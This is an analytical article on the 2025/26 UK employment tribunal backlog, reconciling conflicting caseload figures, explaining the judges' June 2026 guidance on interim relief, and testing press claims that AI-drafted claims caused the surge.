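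Vos gave his speech in the same month that Judge Annand refused CX's 47 pages. He and the law firm Penningtons also disagree about what documents were like before AI. Vos finds AI-assisted documents shorter and clearer than unassisted ones, whereas Penningtons describes unassisted claims as typically concise and "emotionally raw". Neither gives any numbers. They may be thinking of different documents, since Vos heads the civil courts and not the employment tribunals, and a chatbot improves a rambling legal argument more than a short account of what happened at work.

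How people use the tool probably matters as well. Vos told the same audience that an AI summary of one page is likely to be accurate, but the more material a model is given, the more likely it is to miss the point. The warehouse worker could have asked for a one-page account of what happened, in date order and without legal argument, which a judge could have worked from.

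## The year to March 2026, when the backlog reached 64,000

The employment tribunals received about 50,000 single claims between April 2025 and March 2026, 39% more than in the year before. They disposed of 26,000, which was 12% fewer, and had 64,000 still open on 31 March, a rise of 55%. The Ministry of Justice published these figures on 11 June 2026, two months before the press reports that blamed AI.

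The tribunals finished 52 claims for every 100 they received, down from about 82 a year earlier. At the 2025/26 pace, they would have needed two and a half years to clear the open claims, even if nobody had filed another.

The backlog grew by about 6,000 a quarter from roughly 46,000 at the end of June 2025. The Ministry of Justice counted 52,000 at the end of September, and MFMac (2026) reported 58,000 for the end of December. The backlog kept growing after March, and the ministry put it at 70,000 at the end of June 2026. In that quarter the tribunals received 14,000 single claims and disposed of 6,100. Receipts were 28% higher than a year earlier, compared with a 50% rise in January to March, but one quarter is too little to show that the growth in claims is levelling off. The ministry's next quarterly figures are due on 10 December 2026.

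The press correctly called 64,000 a record, though the series is fairly short, starting in 2017 according to Work Rights Centre findings reported by Labour Hub. The previous peak in the ministry's series was 44,000, in late 2020.

### How 64,000, 74,320 and 531,000 can all be right

On the day the ministry published the figure of 64,000, HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the tribunals, published a figure of 74,320 in a monthly data set (HMCTS, 2026). The HMCTS figure is for the end of April, a month later, and unlike the ministry's, it adds one lead case for each group of multiple claims to the single claims.

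If 300 council workers bring an equal pay claim together, they add nothing to the 64,000, which counts only single claims. They add one lead case to the monthly HMCTS count and 300 to the total of 531,000, which covers everyone with an open claim. The 64,000 single claims and 7,500 lead cases open at the end of March add up to 71,500, close to the 71,238 that HMCTS showed for the same date.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
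|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | End of March 2026 | Single claims |
| 70,000 | End of June 2026 | Single claims |
| Over 65,000 | December 2025 | Single claims and lead cases |
| 68,192 | End of January 2026 | Single claims and lead cases |
| 74,320 | End of April 2026 | Single claims and lead cases |
| 79,336 | End of July 2026 | Single claims and lead cases |
| 531,000 | End of March 2026 | Single claims and every person in a multiple |

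The law firm BCLP circulated the January figure in *Record backlog at the Employment Tribunal in England and Wales* (2026). The legal expenses insurer ARAG publicised the April figure in Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall*. The July figure comes from a later edition of HMCTS's monthly data (2026) and implies about 72,000 single claims, excluding lead cases.

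HMCTS keeps revising the monthly figures, and recent revisions have mostly lowered the open caseload. The January total was 68,192 when BCLP reported it in March. It was 66,660 in the May edition (HMCTS, 2026), 65,950 in June and 64,052 in September. One reason is that the tribunals record some closures late. For March 2026, HMCTS first counted 2,101 disposals, then 2,402 and finally 2,766. The first caseload figure published for a month therefore tends to be too high.

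The 64,000 figure was probably about 2,000 too high. Between June and September, HMCTS cut its monthly total for the end of March by 2,218, which would leave just under 62,000 single claims. The ministry's quarterly figures also imply a total of about 62,000, because 14,000 claims came in and 6,100 were closed from April to June, leaving 70,000 open. That would still be about 50% more than a year earlier.

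Some published figures are wrong. *Employment tribunal cases on the rise*, by Peninsula, a firm that advises employers, gives 52,400 new cases for January to March 2026. That is the total for the whole year to March 2026, made up of 50,000 single claims and 2,400 lead cases. Hornsey and Larter, of the employers' firm DAC Beachcroft, put single-claim disposals for the same quarter at 3,800, but the tribunals' newest database alone recorded 5,500.

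### Two versions of the year before

The ministry's percentages imply that in 2024/25 the tribunals received about 36,000 single claims, disposed of 29,500 and ended the year with 41,000 open. But in October 2025 Judge Barry Clarke, president of the tribunals in England and Wales, gave users higher figures for that year, with 42,000 received, 32,000 disposed of and 45,000 open (Employment Tribunals, *Minutes of the National User Group meeting*, 2025).

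Clarke was quoting official figures that the Ministry of Justice had published in June 2025, before it corrected the double counting. The ministry had warned that the figures included an excess of about 4,500 receipts since July 2022 and 4,000 open cases, and Clarke passed the warning on at the same meeting. The ministry corrected the count that December without changing the definition of a "single claim".

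The correction to the open caseload matched the warning almost exactly, since 45,000 less 4,000 is 41,000. The other two corrections were larger than the warning had suggested. Receipts for 2024/25 alone fell by about 6,000, more than the excess the ministry had estimated for nearly three years. Disposals fell by about 2,500, though the warning had mentioned no error in them.

The revised opening caseload of 41,000 fits the year's receipts and disposals much better than the earlier figure of 45,000. Receipts exceeded disposals by about 24,000 in 2025/26, so starting from 41,000 gives 65,000 open cases in March 2026, and rounding accounts for most of the difference from the reported 64,000. Starting from 45,000 gives 69,000, which is 5,000 too many.

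The old figure of 45,000 is still in use, however. Hornsey and Larter compared it with the new total of 64,000 and reported a rise of 42%, whereas the ministry reports 55%.

### What the growth consists of

The backlog grew by 24,000 in 2025/26. It would have grown by 6,500 even if receipts and disposals had both stayed at the previous year's levels. The rise in receipts added another 14,000, and the fall in disposals added 3,500. The table repeats this calculation on the old base.

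| | Revised base | Original base |
|---|---|---|
| Received in 2024/25 | 36,000 | 42,000 |
| Disposed of in 2024/25 | 29,500 | 32,000 |
| Gap that already existed | 6,500 | 10,000 |
| Added by extra receipts | 14,000 | 8,000 |
| Added by fewer disposals | 3,500 | 6,000 |
| Total | 24,000 | 24,000 |

Extra claims explain a third of the backlog's growth on the original base and nearly 60% on the revised base. The original figures showed receipts rising by 19% and disposals falling by 19%, so a reader might reasonably have blamed both equally. The correction increased the share of the growth in which AI could have played the largest role.

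But this calculation does not settle who or what was at fault, because it uses the previous year's output as the baseline and counts every claim above the previous year's number as extra. Disposals usually rise with receipts, because some of the additional claimants settle or withdraw without needing much of a judge's time. If the tribunals had gone on finishing 82 claims for every 100 they received, they would have disposed of 41,000 in 2025/26, and the backlog would have grown by only 9,000. By that measure, most of the growth came from the tribunals' failure to keep up.

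The tribunals have kept up with more claims in the past. In 2012/13, before the fees, they received 54,704 single claims and disposed of 56,011, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunals* (2024). In 2009/10, during the recession, they received 71,280 and disposed of 65,018. The 26,000 disposals in 2025/26 are close to the 25,068 in 2020/21, when the pandemic closed hearing rooms.

### More disputes, and a different mix

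Most of the additional claims first reached Acas as additional disputes. Its representative told the October user group that it had received 71,000 requests for early conciliation by the end of September 2025, 26% more than a year earlier. *Employment Tribunals Under Strain* (2026), an account for employers by the law firm Herrington Carmichael, reports that the year's count had passed 135,000 by the group's next meeting, on 12 March 2026, and that one week in February had brought more than 3,600 requests.

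The share of these disputes that went on to a tribunal hardly changed over the year. According to Acas, 69% of the notifications made in October to December 2024 did not lead to a tribunal claim. A year later the figure was 68%, after a dip to 64% in July to September. So the main change was that more workers started the process, and whatever encouraged them did so before they reached the claim form.

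The largest groups of notifications to Acas were unfair dismissal (37,000), wages (28,000) and disability discrimination (24,000). The same three lead in the tribunals, where a claim can contain several complaints, each on one legal ground. In January to March 2026, unfair dismissal made up 23% of the complaints in new single claims, up one percentage point in a year. Disability discrimination made up 16%, up three points, and unauthorised deductions from wages 13%, up one.

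Peninsula reported much more dramatic rises for the same quarter: 79% in a year for disability discrimination claims, 112% for whistleblowing, 122% for minimum wage and 227% for claims under TUPE, the rules that protect staff when a business changes hands. But the breakdown by type covers only claims on the newest database, which was still replacing the old one. The ministry calls year-on-year comparisons of those numbers "meaningless" until the move is complete, and publishes only changes in each type's share.

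That warning is sound, but the distortion looks fairly small. The new database held about three-quarters of incoming single claims in early 2025 and four-fifths in early 2026. Adjusted for this, disability claims rose by about 65% rather than 79%, and whistleblowing claims nearly doubled. Both still grew faster than single claims overall, which rose by 50%. The TUPE figure deserves less attention, because such claims are usually few and a handful of business sales can multiply them.

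Clarke told tribunal users in October 2025 that the open track, which takes discrimination and whistleblowing claims, had grown to 60% of all claims received, from about 30% ten to fifteen years earlier. Clarke said the share was approaching 70% in London. By March 2026 the national share was 61%.

Law firms' reports of the March meeting differ on how large the share was fifteen to twenty years ago. Herrington Carmichael gives 20–25%. *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026), by didlaw, a firm that acts for employees, puts it at around 15%. It also describes all of the 61% as discrimination claims, leaving out whistleblowing.

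Clarke's percentages suggest that the tribunals had an easier mix of cases in 2012/13 than in 2025/26. If 30% of claims were on the open track in 2012/13, judges received about 16,000 complex new cases that year. At 60%, they received about 30,000 in 2025/26. The number of complex cases had nearly doubled, although the total number of single claims was slightly lower. The estimate is rough because Clarke's percentages are for England and Wales, while the totals include Scotland.

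Complex disputes are also more likely to go from conciliation to a tribunal. In January to March 2025, open-track cases were 37% of the disputes that individual workers brought to Acas but 55% of the claim forms that reached the tribunals. By July to September 2025, their share at Acas had risen to 41%, according to Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*. Some of the gap may come from workers who add a discrimination complaint when they fill in the claim form, as the chatbot did for the invented warehouse worker.

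The average claim did not contain more complaints, however. New single claims on the latest database had about 2.2 complaints each in early 2026, compared with 2.3 a year before. The kind of complaint did change. Claims that the tribunals closed in early 2026 contained an average of 2.0 complaints, and those still open contained 2.4, so the tribunals seem to be closing simpler cases first while harder ones accumulate.

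Disability discrimination has become by far the most common type of discrimination claim, and Herrington Carmichael reports that it makes up almost half of them. Such cases often depend on medical evidence and on what the employer knew about the worker's condition. Clarke said that many of these claimants also need adjustments to the hearing, such as extra breaks, which can cause further delay.

### Why the tribunals finished fewer claims

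Judges seem to have sat for about as many days in 2025/26 as in the year before, although the fall in disposals is usually attributed to a shortage of judges. According to the ministry's September 2026 bulletin, employment cases made up 20% of all tribunal sittings in 2025/26, and its figures for the other tribunals imply a total of around 170,000. That works out at between 33,000 and 35,000 days for the employment tribunals, compared with 33,787 the year before. Even at the bottom of that range, sitting days would have fallen by only 2%, while disposals fell by 12%.

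Each day of hearings therefore produced fewer finished claims, most likely because the mix of cases had changed. Long cases quickly use up a tribunal's hearing days. In October 2025 Omar Khalil, the regional judge at the London South tribunal in Croydon, said the tribunal could fit in only four hearings of ten days or more, 12 of six to nine days and 15 of five days each month. Those 31 cases take at least 187 days of hearings, enough for 187 one-day wage or dismissal claims.

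Khalil's tribunal had begun to split long hearings across separate weeks or months, so that it could at least start them. It was also asking some claimants with many allegations to choose which ones to bring to a first hearing.

Cancelled hearings waste some of the remaining time. The London East tribunal was listing three cases for each judge because it expected some to settle or drop out. When too few did, a case had no judge and went back into the queue, usually for another three to six months. Hornsey and Larter report that tribunals often cancel hearings for lack of judges. They also think cases have become less likely to settle because Acas conciliators are overloaded. If they are right, fewer settlements would reduce disposals even if judges worked as before.

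A little of the fall in disposals comes from late record-keeping. By September 2026, HMCTS had added about 730 disposals to its June figures for the nine months from July 2025 to March 2026. That is a fifth of the apparent drop of 3,500, although late entries may also have raised the previous year's figures.

Mediation helped limit the backlog. Benjimin Burgher, the regional judge for London East, told tribunal users in October 2025 that 72% of mediations led by judges succeeded and that they had saved more than 3,000 hearing days. The tribunals had trained another 40 judges to mediate.

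### Twenty-five and a half judges

To reduce the backlog, the tribunals sought the equivalent of 36 full-time salaried judges for England and Wales during 2025, with 11 needed in London South alone. They recruited the equivalent of 25.5. According to didlaw, the whole shortfall was in London, at the Central, South and East tribunals. Herrington Carmichael reports Clarke as saying that the cost of living in the capital put candidates off and that they were less willing to move. The tribunals eased the shortage slightly by letting some judges divide their work between London and another region.

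None of this could have helped much before the end of March. Appointments announced in April 2026 took effect in the summer, with one judge joining the Wales region on 1 June and another joining London South on 13 July, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Employment Judge* page. Meanwhile, judges kept leaving. Midlands East had lost capacity through retirements and transfers, and its acting regional judge said in October 2025 that it was already listing cases for late 2027 or early 2028.

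The tribunals fell behind by 24,000 claims in 2025/26, and filling every post would have only narrowed that gap. They disposed of about three claims for every four days that judges sat. Assuming a full-time judge sits for 200 days a year, 36 would dispose of about 5,500 claims a year, and the missing 10.5 would account for about 1,600.

The tribunals opened a larger recruitment competition, for 55 full-time judges, on 12 March 2026 and closed it on 9 April. The previous competition was under way in October 2025 and its judges apparently began work in summer 2026, so the next group were unlikely to start before the end of that year. Clarke told the user group meeting, also on 12 March, that waiting times might get worse before they stabilised.

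## June 2026: the surge in interim relief applications and the judges' guidance

On 22 June 2026, eleven days after the Ministry of Justice published the figure of 64,000, the two presidents of the employment tribunals issued guidance titled *Applications for interim relief*. Judge Barry Clarke and his Scottish counterpart, Judge Susan Walker, wrote that these applications, which are heard ahead of other claims, had risen sharply and that many showed signs of AI use. They gave a figure for the increase, which lawyers and journalists interpreted in very different ways.

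### An emergency order for a few kinds of dismissal

Interim relief keeps a dismissed employee in work, or at least on the payroll, until a tribunal decides the unfair dismissal claim. Parliament created it in 1975 to protect trade union organisers. *Interim relief*, by Penningtons Manches Cooper, explains that an employer could break an organising campaign by sacking the activist who led it. Any compensation might come 18 months later, when the campaign was over. A 1998 Act extended the remedy to whistleblowers, who now make most of the applications.

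Employees can apply for interim relief only if they say they were dismissed mainly for one of a short list of reasons. The list covers whistleblowing, union membership and activities, and blacklisting. It also covers work as a health and safety representative, a pension trustee or a staff representative on redundancies, business transfers or working time. Ordinary unfair dismissal and discrimination claims do not qualify.

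The hypothetical warehouse worker could apply for interim relief because she had told her manager that pallets were blocking a fire exit. She would have to file her claim by 9 March, seven days after her dismissal on 2 March, although she would have until June to bring an ordinary claim. The tribunal cannot extend the seven-day deadline.

In *Ms P Halstead vs 6ix Process Design Limited* (2026), an Employment Tribunals judgment, a finance director said her boss had dismissed her in a late-night email on 17 January 2026. She filed on 23 February. Her employer said it had dismissed her on 20 February, which would have put her within the deadline. The judge agreed with her about the date, so her application was too late and the judge had to refuse it.

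Seven days leaves little time for conciliation, so an applicant can skip Acas by ticking a box on the ET1. However, ticking the box does not count as applying for interim relief, and the tribunal rejects the form if it contains no such application. The exemption covers only the unfair dismissal complaint, so the tribunal would reject the warehouse worker's claim for a week's holiday pay unless she had already obtained an Acas certificate.

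Skipping Acas also avoids the wait for a conciliator, which was five weeks in October 2025, according to the Employment Tribunals user group minutes. But about two-thirds of the disputes that go to Acas never become tribunal claims, and a worker who goes straight to the tribunal gives up that chance to end the dispute before filing.

### "A pretty good chance"

Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, the judge must think it "likely" that the claimant will prove the prohibited reason at the final hearing. In 1978 the EAT interpreted "likely" as "a pretty good chance of success". This test is harder to meet than the balance of probabilities, though the phrase might suggest the opposite to someone without legal training. Later EAT rulings require a likelihood significantly higher than 51%, and the presidents describe the test as closer to certainty than to probability. A claimant with a 60% chance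 of winning the case should therefore fail to get interim relief.

The EAT set a high threshold for interim relief because an employer under an order has to keep paying the claimant until the case ends and, as Penningtons notes, cannot get the money back even if it wins.

A whistleblower also has to meet the test on every part of the claim. She needs a pretty good chance of showing that she disclosed information and did not just make an allegation, that she reasonably believed the information tended to show wrongdoing of a kind listed in the Act, that she reasonably believed the disclosure was in the public interest, and that it was the main reason for her dismissal. If she has an 80% chance on each of these four points, and they are independent, her chance of proving all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Judges do not calculate it this way, but the example shows why the presidents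 warned that every additional dispute makes an order less likely.

The judge normally hears no witnesses. The hearing also takes place long before the two sides exchange documents and statements, according to Howard Kennedy's *Interim relief and whistleblowing*, so the claimant has to prove the employer's motive without seeing most of the evidence. If the employer offers a plausible alternative reason, the judge usually cannot tell who is right.

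This happened to a bar worker with seven weeks' service in *Ms O Nicholson v Young & Co's Brewery PLC* (2026). She said the pub company had dismissed her for raising safety concerns. Her manager said he had lost trust in her over how she recorded her breaks and handled a tip, and she disputed his evidence. Employment Judge Cawthray wrote that "Either reason might be correct" and refused the application. The warehouse worker would probably fail in the same way. It helps her case that a colleague got only a warning for stealing, but a judge would want to hear the manager explain why the two were treated differently.

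### What an order is worth

If an application succeeds, the judge first asks the employer to give the employee the old job back (reinstatement). An employer that refuses can offer a different job on terms that are no worse (re-engagement), which the employee may turn down if that is reasonable. If the employer refuses both, or does not come to the hearing, the judge orders the contract to continue, and the employee gets full pay and benefits without working. Penningtons says most employers refuse to take the employee back, so this is the usual outcome of a successful application.

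The order is worth more when the queue is longer. If the warehouse worker earned £2,000 a month, it would bring her £12,000 over a six-month wait for her final hearing and £60,000 over a wait of two and a half years. HCR Law's *Rare to routine* (2026) warns employers that they may be paying for two or even three years.

The backlog therefore gives workers a reason to apply for interim relief that has nothing to do with AI, and Penningtons lists it first when explaining the surge. These applications in turn lengthen the wait for other cases, because tribunals postpone other hearings to make room for them.

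### Why a chatbot might suggest it

Someone who has just lost their wages may well ask a chatbot how to get paid again soon. It is reasonable for the chatbot to mention interim relief, since few other tribunal remedies could restore a salary within weeks. But the chatbot has only the worker's account, and on that account the employer's stated reason for the dismissal is false and the claim looks likely to succeed.

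The deadline also makes chatbots more attractive, because a dismissed worker will struggle to find a free adviser and get an appointment within seven days but can have a chatbot draft the application the same evening. HCR Law, which defends employers against these applications, says AI tools suggest interim relief even to claimants who would do better without it. The firm also thinks social media and news coverage have made workers more aware of their rights.

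In October 2025, eight months before the guidance, Clarke told tribunal users that people without lawyers were using AI to draft overcomplicated documents. He named more interim relief applications as a "possible consequence", along with more requests for reconsideration and inflated schedules of loss. He said AI use was usually obvious, "at least at the moment", and that he understood why people without legal advice turned to it. He had set up a working group of judges to study the technology.

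By June the presidents were more definite, writing that the applications "often" indicated the use of AI. They did not give a proportion or explain how judges could tell. Lawyers who welcomed the guidance were cautious about attributing the surge to AI. Penningtons wrote that the role of AI "can only be inferred from practice", and the barristers' chambers 5 Essex, in *Interim Relief Applications* (2026), called it "presumed".

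Short service gives some workers another motive to allege whistleblowing. The bar worker and the finance director both lacked the two years' service needed for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim but not for a whistleblowing one. The finance director's employer accused her of manufacturing a whistleblowing complaint to get round the two-year rule. A worker with short service has good reason to search old emails for a protected disclosure, and a chatbot makes the search easier.

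### Twenty a month, but where?

The presidents wrote that tribunals across Great Britain once received "perhaps 20" interim relief applications a year, and that now "most offices are receiving a similar number each month". The monthly figure is for a single office, not the whole country.

Law Gazette reported a rise from 20 a year to 20 a month across Britain, which would be a twelvefold increase. Clarkslegal's *New guidance on interim relief* also gave no figure per office. Freeths' *Employment Tribunal statistics* made a different mistake, giving the old figure as 20 a year at each tribunal, which implies the same multiple. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom employment tribunal interim relief guidance issued* (2026) gave 20 a month for the whole system as the level before the surge. 5 Essex, Howard Kennedy and the barrister Catherine Urquhart, in 42BR's *Judges warn that AI-generated claims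 for interim relief are clogging up* (2026), read the new figure as 20 a month at each office. BrightHR's *Should AI-written grievances be banned?* reported a hundredfold increase.

The choice between them depends on the number of offices. The official booklet for claimants, *Making a claim to an employment tribunal (T420)*, lists 16 addresses, but one, Cambridge, is only a hearing venue run by the Watford office. That leaves 15 offices (ten in England, one in Wales and four in Scotland), so "most" means at least eight.

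| | Eight offices | All 15 offices |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a month, at 20 each | 160 | 300 |
| Applications a year | 1,920 | 3,600 |
| Multiple of the old 20 a year | 96 | 180 |
| Judge-hours a month, at three hours each | 480 | 900 |
| Judge-days a year, at two applications a day | 960 | 1,800 |

The hundredfold reading therefore fits what the presidents wrote. The national total is probably well below 300 a month, since small offices such as Dundee are unlikely to receive as many applications as London. But 20 a month nationally would mean only one or two per office, and the presidents would hardly have complained that so few were displacing other hearings.

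HCR Law's figures, published a month before the guidance, support the higher reading. The firm reported that applications in some regions had risen from about one a month to between two and four a week, or roughly 9 to 17 a month. Two or three such regions would together exceed 20 a month.

The present volume is better established than the size of the increase, which depends heavily on the old figure of "perhaps" 20 a year. If even two regions used to get one application a month each, they would have received 24 a year, more than the presidents' total for the whole of Britain. HCR Law's numbers imply that applications in those regions rose about 9 to 17 times, far short of a hundredfold. Penningtons went through the tribunals' published decisions back to February 2017 and found that interim relief decisions had roughly trebled since 2023. That count misses cases that settled before the hearing,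 so it understates the rise, though perhaps not by enough to account for a hundredfold increase.

Even at their present volume, interim relief applications are a small share of all claims. The tribunals received about 4,700 new single claims a month between April and June 2026. Between 160 and 300 applications a month would be 3% to 6% of that, and some of those workers would have brought a claim anyway. The surge can explain only a small part of the 39% rise in single claims in 2025/26.

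### Sixty hours at each office

The presidents set a standard hearing length of three hours. The judge gets an hour to read the papers, each side has half an hour to argue, and the judge then takes an hour to decide and give reasons. At an office with 20 applications a month, that comes to 60 hours of a judge's time.

If a judge can hear two interim relief applications in a day, 60 hours is ten working days. That is enough time for one ten-day hearing, and London South can fit in only four hearings of ten days or more each month.

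Across Britain the applications would use between 960 and 1,800 judge-days a year, or about 3% to 5% of the roughly 34,000 days that judges sit. In 2025/26 the tribunals finished about three claims for every four sitting days, so at that rate judges could finish between 700 and 1,400 claims a year in the same time. The tribunals received about 24,000 more single claims that year than they finished. Interim relief applications take up a lot of scarce judges' time given how few succeed, but they are a minor part of the backlog.

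These figures leave out some of the delay and extra work that the applications cause. The law requires a tribunal to hear an application as soon as practicable and to postpone it only in special circumstances, so the application often takes a slot that someone else has been waiting for. Postponing a three-day hearing to free a judge for one morning can lose much more than a morning of hearing time. Parties also apply for costs against each other afterwards. If the tribunal refuses the application, the claim still needs a final hearing in front of a full tribunal or another judge.

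Urgent applications still take weeks to reach a judge. The finance director waited three weeks and the bar worker six.

### A case with 119 documents

The presidents were also concerned about the growing number of pages filed with the applications. The company Chiesi dismissed Dr J Ndikum, a medical manager, on 13 February 2026, and he filed his claim six days later without a lawyer. He attached 143 pages setting out his case, much of it in dense text. He kept sending documents over the next eight weeks, until the tribunal's file held 119, nearly all of them his. They included a schedule of 90 alleged misrepresentations by the company and a "get up to speed quickly judicial map". Chiesi's bundle had 614 pages.

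In *Dr J Ndikum v Chiesi Ltd* (2026), the employment tribunal in Manchester set aside two days, one of them just for reading. In his judgment, Judge Phil Allen described the documents at length without attributing them to AI.

The judge found three different lists of the whistleblowing disclosures. Two were in the claim form, with 14 and six entries. Ndikum had needed to file within seven days, and he wrote the third list, with 21 entries, after he had more time to think. The judge could consider only the lists in the claim form. One disclosure, about the effect of a colleague's conduct on other staff, had a stronger public interest argument than the rest, but it was on the list of 21 and not clearly on either of the others.

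Most of the remaining disclosures seemed to concern Ndikum's own health, treatment and grievances. The judge thought Ndikum might persuade a tribunal at the final hearing that these were also in the public interest, but could not say he was likely to.

The judge accepted "very valid criticisms" of how Chiesi had dismissed the claimant, including the absence of a right of appeal. The dismissal letter also cited allegations he had made against the company and named people, which could help him show at the final hearing that they were linked to his dismissal. But an unfair procedure does not prove that he was dismissed for whistleblowing, and the judge said the complexity of the case "did not assist" him in showing that he would probably win. Nobody showed the judge the wording of any of the disclosures at the hearing. A one-page list of them, with the most important emails attached, would have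 given the judge something to assess.

### What the presidents changed

Under the guidance, a case like this should now get a three-hour video hearing before one judge. A judge who read both sides' bundles in the allotted hour would have under five seconds a page. The presidents therefore tell judges to make the parties pick out their most important documents and to consider only those. In a whistleblowing case, these will usually include the written disclosures and the dismissal letter.

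The presidents expect judges to set limits case by case, which might cover the pages in a bundle or the words in witness statements and written arguments. They did not set a maximum for either. Under the guidance, judges can extend the three hours only in exceptional circumstances. Judges must take the guidance into account but do not have to follow it.

The passage on AI is one short paragraph. The presidents have "no objection in principle" to people using AI, but say it often results in submissions that are too long and complex, include irrelevant material and miss the key points. People who use it are responsible for making sure what they submit is "concise, relevant and accurate".

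The word "accurate" in the guidance plainly covers invented cases, but the guidance does not mention them. It also contains no threat of sanctions for citing them, although some commentators have said it does. A judge who wants to penalise a false citation has to use the tribunals' existing powers, such as a costs order for unreasonable conduct.

Tribunals cannot save time by refusing applications without properly looking at them. In another 2026 case, a worker on probation said that his employer had dismissed him for raising a safety issue, but the employer said it had decided to dismiss him for poor performance three days earlier. A tribunal refused interim relief, but the EAT overturned the refusal because the tribunal had not assessed his chances as required, according to Employment Cases Update's *Duffy v BXTR 3 LTD t/a House of Gods* (2026). The EAT sent the application back to the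 same tribunal, which must now consider it again.

Applications continued after June. On 14 August, in *Mr A Blunt v Perspectum Ltd* (2026), a judge sitting by video for the Reading tribunal refused one from another claimant without a lawyer. Penningtons thinks the guidance's deterrent effect may depend on whether chatbots change their advice.

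## August 2026: the reports that blamed AI, and the evidence behind them

The August 2026 reports that blamed AI for the backlog relied largely on documents that judges and officials had produced months earlier. The Ministry of Justice's June statistics did not measure AI use, and the presidents' June guidance covered one uncommon kind of application. Judge Barry Clarke had said at a meeting in March that the rise in claims had no obvious explanation.

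### What the judges said in March

Clarke was speaking on 12 March to the tribunals' national user group, whose members include the Confederation of British Industry, the Trades Union Congress and Citizens Advice. Much of what the press later reported about judges and AI comes from the minutes, which are listed on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *National user group* page. According to the minutes, as quoted in Irish Legal News' *Britain*, the judges shared a view that AI was "likely behind an increase in the complexity of claims", and behind more requests for reconsideration, more interim relief applications and inflated schedules of loss.

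Clarke described the judges' view of complexity as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). His Scottish counterpart, Judge Susan Walker, told the meeting about a high volume of correspondence, mostly from people without lawyers and often written with AI.

These anecdotes deserve some weight because they come from judges, who read claims as part of their job and represent neither side. Judges can notice that documents have become longer and harder to follow, but they can't tell from a case file how many claimants would have given up without a chatbot. The judges linked AI to difficult claims and to interim relief, and Clarke did not explain the general rise in claims.

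### How the story grew

The AI explanation predated the figures. In the summer of 2025, City AM's *Inaccurate AI submissions strain overloaded Employment Tribunal* quoted the lawyer Ailie Murray, who said inaccurate AI-drafted claims would further delay an overburdened system. The latest statistic at the time was a 32% rise in the open caseload.

The 64,000 figure appeared on 11 June 2026. Six days later Pinsent Masons (2026) used it to promote a service that helps employers defend claims, partly with the firm's own generative AI. The presidents issued their guidance on 22 June. Within two days a Canadian legal magazine covered it under a headline broader than the guidance. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) could easily lead a reader to think that AI was driving claims of every kind.

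The Financial Times added the example of an employee's grievance that ran to about 1,000 pages and came with a user guide. According to Spire Solicitors' *AI-Assisted Employment Claims*, some lawyers told the newspaper that almost every recent case they had handled contained material that looked AI-generated. By July other law firms, including the Scottish firm BTO in *When ChatGPT writes a grievance*, were repeating the 1,000-page example to employers. However, a grievance is a complaint to the employer, and many never become tribunal claims.

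On 9 August IBTimes UK reported that AI was driving a surge in cases. It described the 64,000 figure as published "alongside" the presidents' guidance, which made the two look like parts of one announcement. They were separate documents, and the guidance covered only interim relief. The article also used the uncorrected figure of 45,000 for the previous year.

The same day, the Chinese technology site DoNews ran a short item, *英就业法庭案件激增，AI代写诉状成主因* (2026), whose headline called AI drafting the main cause of the surge. The item misreported the 39% rise for the whole year as a rise for March alone. According to a disclaimer under the item, an AI model wrote it.

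In a Times article by George Odling, Jessica Bass, a partner at the law firm Oury Clark, said that AI can encourage a "kitchen sink" approach, in which workers include every conceivable claim, however weak. Scottish Legal News also quoted her in the mid-August report whose headline said AI was being blamed for the 39% rise. But nobody quoted in that report blamed AI for the rise. Bass discussed the length and number of allegations, and the judges discussed complexity and particular kinds of application. Danielle Parsons, a partner at Irwin Mitchell, said AI was not the main cause of the delays, which had begun before generative AI was widely used.

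By 25 August, didlaw's *Is it a good idea to use AI to bring a case* (2026), written by the firm's founder, Karen Jackson, had attributed the headline's claim to a judicial source. It said that, according to the March minutes, claims were up 39% because of AI-generated submissions. The minutes cannot be the source of that figure, because it covers the year to 31 March and the group met 19 days before that year ended. Clarke also told the meeting that he had no obvious explanation for the increase.

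The Economist was more careful. Its article begins with interim relief and moves on to the whole system. It says that the data are partial and the judges cautious, though it calls AI their prime suspect. Infobae's *La tragedia de los bienes comunes, edición IA* (2026) is a licensed Spanish translation of the article. The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people each use a shared resource in a way that makes sense for them, but together ruin it for everyone. A free chatbot helps each worker who uses it, but every extra claim lengthens the queue for the rest. The argument is sound, but how much of the queue it explains depends on how many extra claims there are and how much longer each one takes.

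### Does AI bring more claims?

The response to the 2013 fees is a good reason to expect that AI increases the number of claims, but direct evidence is scarce. The law firm Blake Morgan refers to "some evidence" of an increase but cites none.

Most of the available evidence comes from asking employers. In November 2025, Irwin Mitchell's *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints* reported a survey of 200 human resources professionals. Of these, 60% suspected that AI had played a part in at least one grievance, and one in three believed that an employee had used it to prepare a tribunal claim or other litigation. These are suspicions, and "at least one" could mean one grievance in ten or one in a thousand. Irwin Mitchell also asked about the use of AI, so the figures don't distinguish employees who would have sued anyway from those who would not have.

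A later survey of 501 UK employers by Gallagher, an insurance broker and consulting firm, did ask about causes. The press reported the results on 3 December 2026. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reported that one in three employers with rising disputes considered AI-written complaints a "significant cause". The detailed finding is weaker, with 33% of employers that had seen more bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes identifying employees' use of AI to prepare or draft complaints as a "contributing factor".

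That 33% is a share of the employers with rising disputes, and neither Scottish Legal News nor Actuarial Post's *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes* gives the number of employers in that group. If there were 200, then 66 blamed AI, or 13% of all employers surveyed. The question was also about complaints at work, and employers can only guess why a complaint was made. Gallagher also has something to sell. In its announcement, it warns that many employers wrongly think their existing insurance covers tribunal claims, and advises them to speak to their broker.

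The Acas figures are more useful because they count disputes. The share of disputes that went on from Acas to a tribunal barely changed in the year to late 2025. So if AI did bring in many more claimants, it probably did so before they reached the claim form, when workers asked a chatbot whether their employer had broken the law and got the answer yes. Alternatively, chatbots may have led workers to take more weak disputes to Acas, where they ended, while helping more of the other disputes reach a tribunal. The two effects would then offset each other, leaving the share almost unchanged.

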